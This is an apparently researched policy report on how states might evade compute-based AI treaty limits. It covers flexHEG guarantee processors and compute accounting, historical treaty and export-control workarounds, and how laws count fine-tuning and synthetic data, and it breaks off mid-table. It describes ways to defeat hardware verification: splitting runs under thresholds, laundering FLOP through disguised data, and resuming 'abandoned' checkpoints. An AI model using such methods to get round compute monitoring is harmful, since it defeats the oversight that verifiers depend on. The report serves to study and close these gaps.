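# Evading AI compute rules by restructuring workloads

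## What is a compute rule, and what does a chip's compliance verdict tell a treaty partner?

A compute rule is a provision in a law or treaty that applies to an AI project because of the amount or kind of calculation it uses. Compute is the amount of calculation in a computing job, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. A rule can be based on an amount of compute (at most so many FLOP for one model), a rate (no unregistered machine above so many FLOP per second), or the kind of job a machine is running. Such rules already exist in domestic law. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers once a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP.

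The two kinds of job that matter most here are training and inference. Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It starts with a long phase called pre-training, in which a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and keeps adjusting the weights. Shorter rounds afterwards, called post-training or fine-tuning, fit the model to particular tasks. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights.

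Governments worry about what a model can do, and they limit arithmetic as a proxy for limiting capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit capability itself, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP in advance, and in recent years larger training runs have been the main source of more capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes practical reasons from earlier work. Large training runs need power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and FLOP can be counted. Algorithms and datasets are much harder to detect, restrict or measure.

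### A draft agreement and its limits

The running example from here on is a full draft treaty, with commentary, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No state has adopted it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that holds off the development of superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until someone can build it safely. The proposal depends mainly on four numbers.

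| Limit | What it applies to | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | States ban the run |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, including any training of a model older than the agreement | States ban the run |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | The state reports the run beforehand, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| 16 H100-equivalents | A set of AI chips, roughly speaking one that shares a site or a fast network | The chips must sit in a declared facility under monitoring |

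An H100-equivalent is a unit equal to the computing rate of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at half precision (a 16-bit number format).

The top limit is deliberately tight. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so the draft would have ruled out its training. Scher and colleagues wanted a buffer, because later models get more out of each FLOP. The 10^23 limit deals with a different problem. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. No treaty can call those back, but it can stop people from modifying them heavily. (The commentary gives old models as the target of this limit. The definition is wider and takes in any training run that follows a model's pre-training.)

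Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at realistic but optimistic settings need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small, unregistered cluster could therefore cross the reporting threshold in about a week, but would find it impractical to reach the banned scale.

The draft also specifies how to count operations. An operation on 8-bit numbers is less work than one on 16-bit numbers, and a developer might hope to lower the total by switching formats. The draft therefore uses the raw number of operations or the half-precision (16-bit) equivalent, whichever is higher.

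Training runs below the lowest threshold, 10^22, don't have to be reported or approved. Above it, a state must give access to all the training code and data, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. A developer who stays under 10^22, or appears to, therefore avoids nearly all scrutiny of how the model was made.

Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing access to the data centres, together with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs. They do not assume that chips can check compliance yet. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a set of chips, the chips stay switched off. In time, they want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow wider use with fewer inspections. With such mechanisms, a verifier (the treaty partner or an international body) would receive a verdict,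 a short signed statement such as "compliant", in place of the details.

### How a chip would produce a verdict

The most developed design for this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes adding two parts to an ordinary AI chip. The first is a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary processor with an openly published design. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data going in and out. The second is a sealed enclosure around both the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its private key, the secret number it uses to sign statements, and can't sign any more.

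Counting operations on one chip is the easy part. A large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so the count has to travel with the data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a way to do it:

1. The operator turns every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its FLOP counter to zero.
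2. As the AI chip works, the counter rises. The figure might come from the chip's own performance counters, from the code it runs or from an estimate based on power use.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor puts a log in front of the data. The log lists every chip that could have contributed to that data, with a FLOP figure for each.
4. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher figure.
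5. When a result such as a finished set of weights leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor can add up the log, compare the sum with the limit and sign a certificate.

Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a log, A has one entry of 2,000 for itself and one of 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips already exchange.

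Guarantee processors hold detailed receipts of the form "chips A, B and C contributed these amounts to this result". To protect secrets, they can reduce those receipts to a total, and then reduce the total to the statement "trained with less than X FLOP", where X is the treaty's limit. The verifier checks the signature and learns that the count fell below the limit, but never sees the count, the model's structure or the data.

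Data from outside the cluster is hard to account for because it could be the product of an earlier job, disguised as ordinary training data with no FLOP recorded for it. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". They propose logging the size and a digital fingerprint of all incoming data. An auditor would then have to vouch for the data, or the operator would have to wait before using it. Small amounts could go unexplained as long as the log keeps a tally of them.

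A certificate of this kind covers one model. A treaty partner also wants to know that no other, larger model exists, so the guarantee processors would have to combine receipts for everything a data centre did. If the jobs add up to the centre's full capacity, and none of them contributed to a run above the limit, then no such run took place there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole framework on this method, known as compute accounting. Under that framework, a state shows compliance by accounting for all its large-scale compute, including a check that it has no hidden data centres.

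None of this hardware is ready to use. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. They estimated that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version for leading chips, with deployment in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. A year later Ansari still rated both flexHEG claims and on-chip FLOP metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry it. At that pace, a project begun in April 2026 would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Current Nvidia chips do have counters that track FLOP, but they were built for debugging, and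 Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A treaty signed now would have to depend on inspectors, much as the draft does.

### Three ways to beat the rule

Suppose, though, that the hardware exists and works. A state that wants both a forbidden model and a clean record still has three routes.

The most obvious way for a state to make the verdict false is tampering, either by compromising the factory that makes the guarantee processors or by altering devices after delivery. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes supervised production, chip tracking and random testing to counter this. If inspectors randomly select one finished device in a thousand for close examination, and 1,000 devices have been altered, there is a 63 percent chance that they examine at least one altered device.

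A state can also do the forbidden work secretly on chips outside the system, either from a hidden production line or a stockpile of older hardware. Every verdict it hands over may be true, but none covers the chips doing that work. This is harder to hide at larger scale. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

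The third route is restructuring, in which the state rearranges real work so that it passes the rule's test but still produces the result the rule was meant to prevent. The state hasn't tampered with the hardware, it has registered any chips the rule requires it to register, and the verdict of "compliant" is true.

Aarne and Petrie's threat list covers tampering and hidden or stockpiled chips. Restructuring appears instead among the limitations at the end of the overview by Petrie and colleagues, who concede that a guarantee processor has little information about where a chip's inputs come from or what happens to its outputs. A developer might train several networks, each within the limit, and send each question to whichever handles it best. The chips could not easily detect that each network is part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a combination to perform worse than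 a single large model. They also think it somewhat unlikely that further tuning or combining models outside the guarantee system would help more than a tenfold increase in compute would. They offer no measurement to support this. If they are right, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold back a determined state about as well as a limit of 10^25 that no one evaded, and negotiators could compensate by setting the limit lower.

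Stronger enclosures and better intelligence about hidden sites don't help against restructuring. Baker and colleagues make the general point that even someone who has robustly verified that a model took fewer than X operations needs a separate analysis of whether that rule serves the policy's aim.

### Where a true verdict can miss the purpose

In the draft agreement the gap between verdict and purpose can open in four places.

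Whether a total is below 10^24 depends on where the run being counted starts and ends. Petrie and colleagues would trace receipts back to the random numbers that a model's weights start from. The draft defines a training run by listing kinds of process (pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and so on) but does not settle when one run ends and another begins.

A compliance verdict also depends on what counts as training. The draft's FLOP limits apply to computation that adjusts a model's weights, so they don't cover running a finished model, even when its outputs are later used to train another model or make the finished model more useful. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave inference on existing models unrestricted because they want people to keep the AI services they have, and because they judged in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence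 by inference alone.

A compute rule must also specify which hardware it covers. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025, to exempt hobbyists and nearly all private owners. Owners below the threshold may compute without supervision, and the verifier is not entitled to a verdict about their chips. Unlike concealing chips, this is lawful as long as the owner does not network them into a larger cluster or use them for prohibited training.

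Compute may also stop tracking capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9×10^24 FLOP today would fit under a 10^24 limit in two years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving by itself, according to the same research. These gains can weaken the rule even if nobody evades it, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

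### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Rival states want only a compliance verdict because a detailed inspection of an AI project would show a competitor how to build one. Petrie and colleagues worry that the transparency current methods require could speed up the race a treaty is meant to slow.

The details that would reveal trade secrets are largely the same ones that would reveal restructuring. Suppose two states each run ten training jobs, and the verifier receives the same signed verdict from both, "every job below 10^22 FLOP". One state's jobs are unrelated models for hospitals and factories. The other's are slices of a single project, each using 9×10^21 FLOP, for a total of nine times the level at which inspectors would have asked for the code and data. To tell the two states apart, the verifier would need to know when the jobs ran, how similar they were and whether the output of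 one became the input of the next, but the guarantee processors remove exactly that information before they sign.

Some proposals fall in between. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers report basic facts about their training runs, so that a regulator can look for many similar runs happening at the same time. Petrie and Aarne mention logs that stay sealed on site until an incident gives someone cause to open them, or logs that regulators receive only after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable. Each option makes the verifier more likely to recognise the ten slices, but the honest state gives up some of the privacy that made the verdict attractive.

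## How have states and firms met the letter of technical limits and defeated their purpose?

No compute treaty is in force, so no state has had a reason to restructure its AI work to evade one. The closest evidence comes from older limits on ships and missiles and from recent limits on chips.

### Ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers each major navy could own. Its negotiators defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count toward the cap. Japan designed the carrier Ryūjō to weigh about 8,000 tons.

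Staying under the tonnage limit produced a poor ship. The designers gave it a light hull with no armour and a single hangar. During construction the navy decided it wanted 48 aircraft aboard, so the builders put a second hangar on top of the first. That raised the sides from 4.6 to 14.9 metres above the water on a narrow hull, and the ship was barely stable in rough seas. It entered service in May 1933 and was back in the dockyard within about a year for ballast and a stronger keel. By 1936 these and later repairs had brought it to about 10,400 tons, more than the limit it was designed to stay under. It could store 48 aircraft but operate only 37 at a time.

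Japan also lost the legal advantage in April 1930, five months after it began building Ryūjō, when the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to small carriers. Japan completed no other ship of the type.

The London negotiators also capped heavy and light cruisers separately and sorted them by the calibre of their guns, with the line at 155 millimetres. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers. It built the four Mogami-class ships with fifteen 155-millimetre guns each, on hulls designed to take larger ones, and from 1939 it replaced them with ten 203-millimetre guns. The treaty's limits on cruisers had expired at the end of 1936, so the swap broke no rule that still bound Japan. Here the gain was real: when the limit ended, Japan had four heavy cruisers that needed only new turrets. (Japan also reported the ships at 8,500 tons when they weighed about 11,000. That was ordinary lying,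 and a state that restructures may well do both.)

### Missiles

In the 1972 Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles and promised not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Americans were worried about the SS-9, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes as the largest and most powerful Soviet missile at the time. Bigger missiles carry more or larger warheads, and enough of those could destroy American missiles in their silos.

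The agreement did not define a "heavy" missile. The American delegation wanted a dividing line based on volume, but the Soviet delegation refused. The two sides did agree that neither would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. The Americans then declared in a unilateral statement that they would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest light missile in service, the Soviet SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres.

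The Soviet Union replaced SS-11s with the SS-19, whose volume was about 100 cubic metres. American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown beyond the agreed margin. That margin was looser than it sounds. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical review of Soviet compliance, pointed out that a cylinder 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper holds 52 percent more. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, insisted that the two sides had meant an increase in only one dimension.

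Sidney Graybeal, who had been the American commissioner on the joint body that handled compliance questions, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979 that the Soviets knew the SS-19's size during the talks and would not accept a definition that outlawed it. The silo rule served its purpose of keeping SS-9s out of SS-11 silos, but "no one should have dreamed" that it dealt with the SS-19, he said.

The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973. The United States did not raise it with them until early 1975, because analysts needed time to measure the missile and officials argued about how to proceed. In 1978 the State Department told the Senate that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. In the next treaty, SALT II, the two governments defined light missiles by launch weight and throw-weight (roughly, the load a missile can deliver). They set the upper limits at the SS-19's own values, making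 it the largest light missile allowed.

### Chips

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. This was legal, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* adds that the restrictions never limited the processing performance of the chips Chinese companies could buy. The companies did lose some efficiency in large clusters.

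The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip outside those limits.

The October 2023 revision replaced the interconnect test with two other measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles; an H100 scores about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip. A data-centre chip now needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its density reached 5.92. Officials added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to equal a forbidden one. Exporters had to notify the government before selling chips just below these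 thresholds to China.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which even the notification tier began for a chip of its density. Nvidia cut most of the H100's arithmetic speed but kept very fast memory, which helps inference more than training. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 as well, and that summer it started granting them. The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload* calls the exchange a "ratchet", in which officials answer each workaround within six to twelve months.

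Officials took far longer to deal with location. The 2023 rule already cites reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. They extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies were based, but only asked for comments on rented computing. A Chinese company could therefore still use rented chips in a third country without the chips being exported to China.

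A rule on remote access came into force on 19 November 2026. It aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies that are based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose parent company is based there. Several sites count as one data centre if their operator networks them to share work as a unified whole. Data centres that were already above the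 threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100-equivalents. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for their 16-chip clusters, that much hardware would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A data centre just within the American rule could therefore still carry out a training run that the draft treaty would ban. The rule also does not combine the computing power of unconnected sites. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster published normal legal advice suggesting that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

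### A chip that judged its own workload

All these limits concerned how a machine was built or who was using it. In February 2021, Nvidia tried limiting a particular kind of job instead. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games, so Nvidia designed a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, to detect the mining of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, and run it at about half speed.

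The limit on that card held for about a month, until Nvidia released a test version of its driver without the limit. Nvidia put a revised limiter on later cards. By August 2021 mining programs had restored those cards to about 70 percent of full speed, and by May 2022 to full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

### Why restructure when a state could simply cheat?

Two disputes with the Soviet Union from the SALT years show how a government can benefit from keeping to an agreement's wording. By 1976 the Soviets were due to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new submarine missiles, and they clearly breached the agreement by being late with 41 of them. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until the work was finished. Howard Stoertz, a US intelligence official, told a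 Senate hearing that the admission must have been difficult and would have needed approval from the highest leadership. In the dispute over the SS-19 missile, where the Soviets had kept to the wording, they admitted nothing and kept the missile.

Once the State Department had found no violation, the United States could only complain and negotiate, because the agreement gave it no grounds to demand a remedy. A treaty partner that discovered a project split into ten permitted jobs would be in much the same position, unless the treaty prohibited circumvention.

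Restructured work can also have an innocent explanation. In 1973 American surveillance found the Soviet Union building about 150 new silos, although the agreement barred new missile launchers. The silos had the blow-away doors and suspension equipment of missile launchers, but the Soviets said they were launch control centres. After talks in 1975 and 1976 the Americans closed the matter, on the basis that the Soviets were by then using the silos as control centres. The explanation seems to have been true, but the question took years to settle, even though the silos were large, fixed and visible from above.

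Reputation may be another reason to keep to the letter of a limit. Robert Buchheim, who also served on the joint commission, told the senators that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private but reacted badly to public accusations of cheating, and he thought most governments were the same. A state with a clean legal record can treat such an accusation as slander. However, Graybeal and Buchheim both said they were not experts on Soviet thinking, and their testimony concerns one government in one decade.

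Meeting only the letter of a limit could also make later agreements harder to reach. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* treats the SS-19 as evidence that the Soviet Union would exploit whatever it technically could. It also warns that Congress would be much less likely to approve a new pact that the Soviets could evade even in part. A state that values the next agreement therefore has some reason to hold back. Restructuring must also produce something the state wants, and Japan's small carrier was hardly worth the effort.

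### What a state can do that a firm cannot

American officials look past a subsidiary by checking where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. This works on companies because their ownership can be traced, but a government can direct a project through universities, ministries and private firms that have no common owner. It could also order or pay two rival companies to share checkpoints (saved copies of a model from which training can resume), which they would not normally do. Each company would then account for only a modest training run.

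Cloud providers are another weak point. The conditions for some US chip licences, published in the Federal Register in 2026, require an outside laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen its remote users. The applicant must also list remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries. The screening depends on the provider being independent of its customers and afraid of losing its supply of chips, and a state-owned provider is not independent when the state is the customer.

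Governments can also take work out of a rule's reach by classifying it as military or national security activity. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state, unlike a company, can give any project that status. Under a treaty with a similar exemption, the parties would argue over whether a secret programme was really military.

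Computing work can also move to countries that have not signed the treaty. Chinese companies moved work abroad by renting chips there, relying on the host country's tolerance and a slow US response. A government could do the same by agreement with a friendly non-member state, whose officials would not have to report to the treaty's members.

Perhaps the biggest advantage states have over firms is that states write the rules that bind them. Nvidia could comment on the 2022 chip controls, which drew 43 public submissions, but it could not veto them. The Soviet delegation used its veto to keep "heavy" missiles undefined while a larger Soviet missile was on the way. A government planning to restructure its AI work would know which terms to leave vague.

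### How well the comparison with AI training holds

In each arms or chip case, the rule-makers limited something they could measure as a proxy for a capability they feared, and the designers met the limit while keeping as much of that capability as they could. How much they kept depended on how closely the measured quantity tracked the capability. A carrier needs tonnage for hangars, armour and stability, so Ryūjō was a bad ship. AI training depends less on the speed of the links between chips, so the H800, with its slower links, was nearly as useful as the chip it replaced. How well a FLOP limit works will depend on how closely FLOP still tracks capability when developers are free to rearrange the work.

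The cases also suggest that treaties are harder to repair than a government's own rules. The US government revised its chip rule in a year without needing anyone's consent. To get a missile definition, it needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, which had benefited from the lack of one, and it got that agreement by accepting the SS-19.

Compute is harder to game than tonnage in one respect. Japan designed the carrier Ryūjō to escape the tonnage count altogether, whereas guarantee processors would count the compute used by every part of a split project.

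Most of the other differences favour the evader. Ships take years to redesign and chips take months, while a developer can rearrange a computing job in software, perhaps within days. Japan, the Soviet Union and Nvidia also produced objects that others could examine. American analysts worked out the SS-19's volume from a distance, and anyone could buy an H800 and test it. A verifier that receives only a verdict may never see the model. A state can also copy a finished model as often as it likes, whereas the SS-19s stayed in silos that the other side could count.

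These cases are famous because somebody found a gap, so a negotiator can't use them to judge how often technical limits have held.

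## Which computation counts toward a training limit?

A developer can stay under a FLOP limit by shifting work into a form that the rule doesn't count. How much a state could gain this way depends on the rule's wording, and lawmakers have already written several versions.

| Rule | Threshold | Compute that the wording counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations | Whatever "trained" means; no mention of fine-tuning |
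| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Recital 111 | 10^25 FLOP | Everything meant to make the model more capable before release |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training; the law also covered models distilled from a covered model |
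| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 operations | Nearly the same wording as California's |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July 2026) | 10^26 operations | The same again, with "substantial" in place of "material" |

These rules decide which developers must report on their models and manage the risks. Unlike the draft treaty, none of them would ban a training run. Developers also supply the figures themselves, and Ansari compared three jurisdictions and found no independent technical means of checking the figures in any of them.

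### How the wording has changed

American rules have become clearer about whether fine-tuning counts toward a training limit. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) pointed out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the executive order left this unclear. California settled the question by adding the compute from every later round of training to that of the original run (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

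Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the original and amended versions of New York's law. The original covered a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million, but it extended to any model made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The amendment removed the cost test, which widened the law, and the distillation provision, which narrowed it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

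The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, counts compute spent on any "substantial modification" of a model, but defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights, which takes no training compute. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for the term.

The bill would also let the department raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. If developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same capability, models below a fixed threshold will become more capable over time, and raising the threshold would let even more capable models through. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

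The EU has the most detailed counting rules. Recital 111 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces) as examples of what counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the general principle that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and list exceptions. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission follows them when enforcing the law, and it has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

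### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer has trained a model with compute just below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, but continuing to train the old one might not if the rule doesn't count fine-tuning.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States should count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the model's original training compute. They had found that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, when it reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute. They argue that fine-tuning below that level mostly adapts abilities the model already has.

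The evidence for 15 percent is thin. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings. They plot three families of fine-tuned models, all of which used less than 10 percent of the original compute. One of them, Minerva, was fine-tuned on mathematical material, and they note that gains can be large in narrow areas like this. A narrow area such as weapons design might matter a great deal to a treaty's purpose, and a 15 percent floor would leave that kind of fine-tuning uncounted.

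A developer could also get around a floor by repeating small rounds of fine-tuning. Ten rounds, each using 14 percent of the total so far, would multiply a model's compute by 3.7 without any round reaching the 15 percent floor. California's wording avoids this because it adds up every round. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids it with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. For a model trained with 9×10^23 FLOP, the 15 percent floor would be 1.35×10^23 FLOP, which is more than the draft permits for post-training.

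The main reason for a floor is to spare developers from measuring every small adjustment. A treaty that relied on guarantee processors like those Petrie and Aarne describe would have little need for a floor, because the processors would carry the count forward automatically.

### The work around the main run

Much of the computation behind a model never changes its weights directly. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, both exclude some of this computation from training compute. The Forum sets out its principles in an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

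Generating synthetic data is the largest use of compute that the Commission counts and the American laws don't mention. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access.

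The Commission leaves out experiments that help only through what people learn from them, such as research that leads to a more efficient training method. The Forum leaves out discarded branches of a model because nothing from them enters the final version. Both exclusions are reasonable for a company that has to file a report. An experiment may inform five later models or none, and there is no clear way to divide its computation among them.

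If a treaty leaves failed training runs out of the total, it should exclude a run only as long as no later job loads its weights. Otherwise, a state could declare a run abandoned, leave it out of the total, and later resume it from a saved checkpoint. Guarantee processors could check this, since their logs track weights from job to job. The logs would not show whether researchers were using lessons they remembered from a failed run. The draft treaty deals with that separately, by restricting research into more efficient training.

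Safety work raises a different problem, because lawmakers don't want to discourage it. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) if they don't make the model more capable. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties, by contrast, depend partly on how much a company spends on AI development over three years, and the bill counts spending on security and evaluation. A company that tests its models more thoroughly would therefore reach the spending thresholds sooner.

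Some safety work changes the weights, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission counts this, like any other compute that updates the model. A treaty should do the same, because fine-tuning for safety looks the same on a chip as any other fine-tuning, and a state could label other work as safety fine-tuning to avoid the limit. Evaluations are safer to exempt, as long as their outputs aren't used as training data.

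### How to count an operation

Developers have moved toward lower-precision arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers, runs faster and takes less memory. The Forum and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Forum reasons that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. The draft treaty uses the higher of the raw and 16-bit-equivalent counts, so its total is never lower than the Forum's or the Commission's.

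One of the two methods the Commission allows for estimating the total is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. That share is often a guess. For one model trained with 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumed 50 percent and got 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent, the same chip-hours would give about 4×10^23.

The other method works from the model's design. For a dense model, which uses all of its weights on every piece of text, the total is roughly

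C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The formula does not work for sparse models, which use only some of their weights on each token. If such a model activates a tenth of its weights at a time, counting all of them overstates the work about tenfold, and counting only the active ones gives a total much closer to the arithmetic performed. A treaty has to specify which, or two states with identical models could report figures ten times apart.

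Developers often save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The Forum and the Commission exclude the repeated operations because they add nothing to the model's capability, but a counter on a chip would include them. If a treaty adopted the exclusion, whether a training run exceeded the limit would depend on a deduction that the developer supplied. It would be simpler to count every operation and set the limit a little higher.

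### Whose compute, and which model?

A compute total is meaningful only if everyone agrees what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything the provider (the company responsible for the model) does to a model from the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

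The definition matters when a developer makes many versions of one pre-trained model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9×10^23 FLOP and makes ten specialised versions, each with another 9×10^22. Counted separately, each version used 9.9×10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's ban threshold. Counted together, they used 1.8×10^24, well over it. The Forum recommends that developers report only the best variant in each six-month period, which would reduce paperwork but leave most of these versions unreported.

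The Forum also counts separately trained networks as separate models unless the developer trained them at least partly together. Under that rule, a group of networks that each answer a share of the questions, as Petrie and colleagues describe, would stay within the limit because each network would have its own training total.

Under the European Commission's one-third test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. When it published the test, the Commission expected few modifications to reach this level, and its *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional.

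The test can leave nobody responsible for a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and another continues with 2.5×10^24. The total, 1.05×10^25, is above the level at which the AI Act presumes a model to be among the most capable. On a literal reading, though, neither company has to notify the Commission, because the first stayed below that level and the second used less than a third of the first company's compute. The Commission could still intervene, because the test is only indicative and the law lets the Commission designate a model on other grounds.

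New York's amended law has a similar gap. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. If two companies each contributed 6×10^25 to a joint model, the model would be over the threshold, but arguably neither company would be a frontier developer. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on California's law, raises the related question of whose changes create a "substantially modified" model that needs a new report.

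A treaty could close these gaps more easily than a domestic law, because its parties are states. Negotiators could treat all work in a state's territory, or under its direction, as the work of one developer. A project shared by two states would raise the same problem again. The safest rule would count the project's full computation against each state's limit, since dividing it between them would let any two friendly governments double the limit by working together.

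### One project under three rules

The table below lists an invented project's computation in units of 10^22 FLOP, so the draft treaty's ban begins at 100. The three right-hand columns show how that limit applies under different counting rules: a narrow reading of California's wording, the Commission's guidelines, and a rule that counts every operation the project performed.

| Item | Compute | California's wording | Commission's guidelines | Every operation |
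|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
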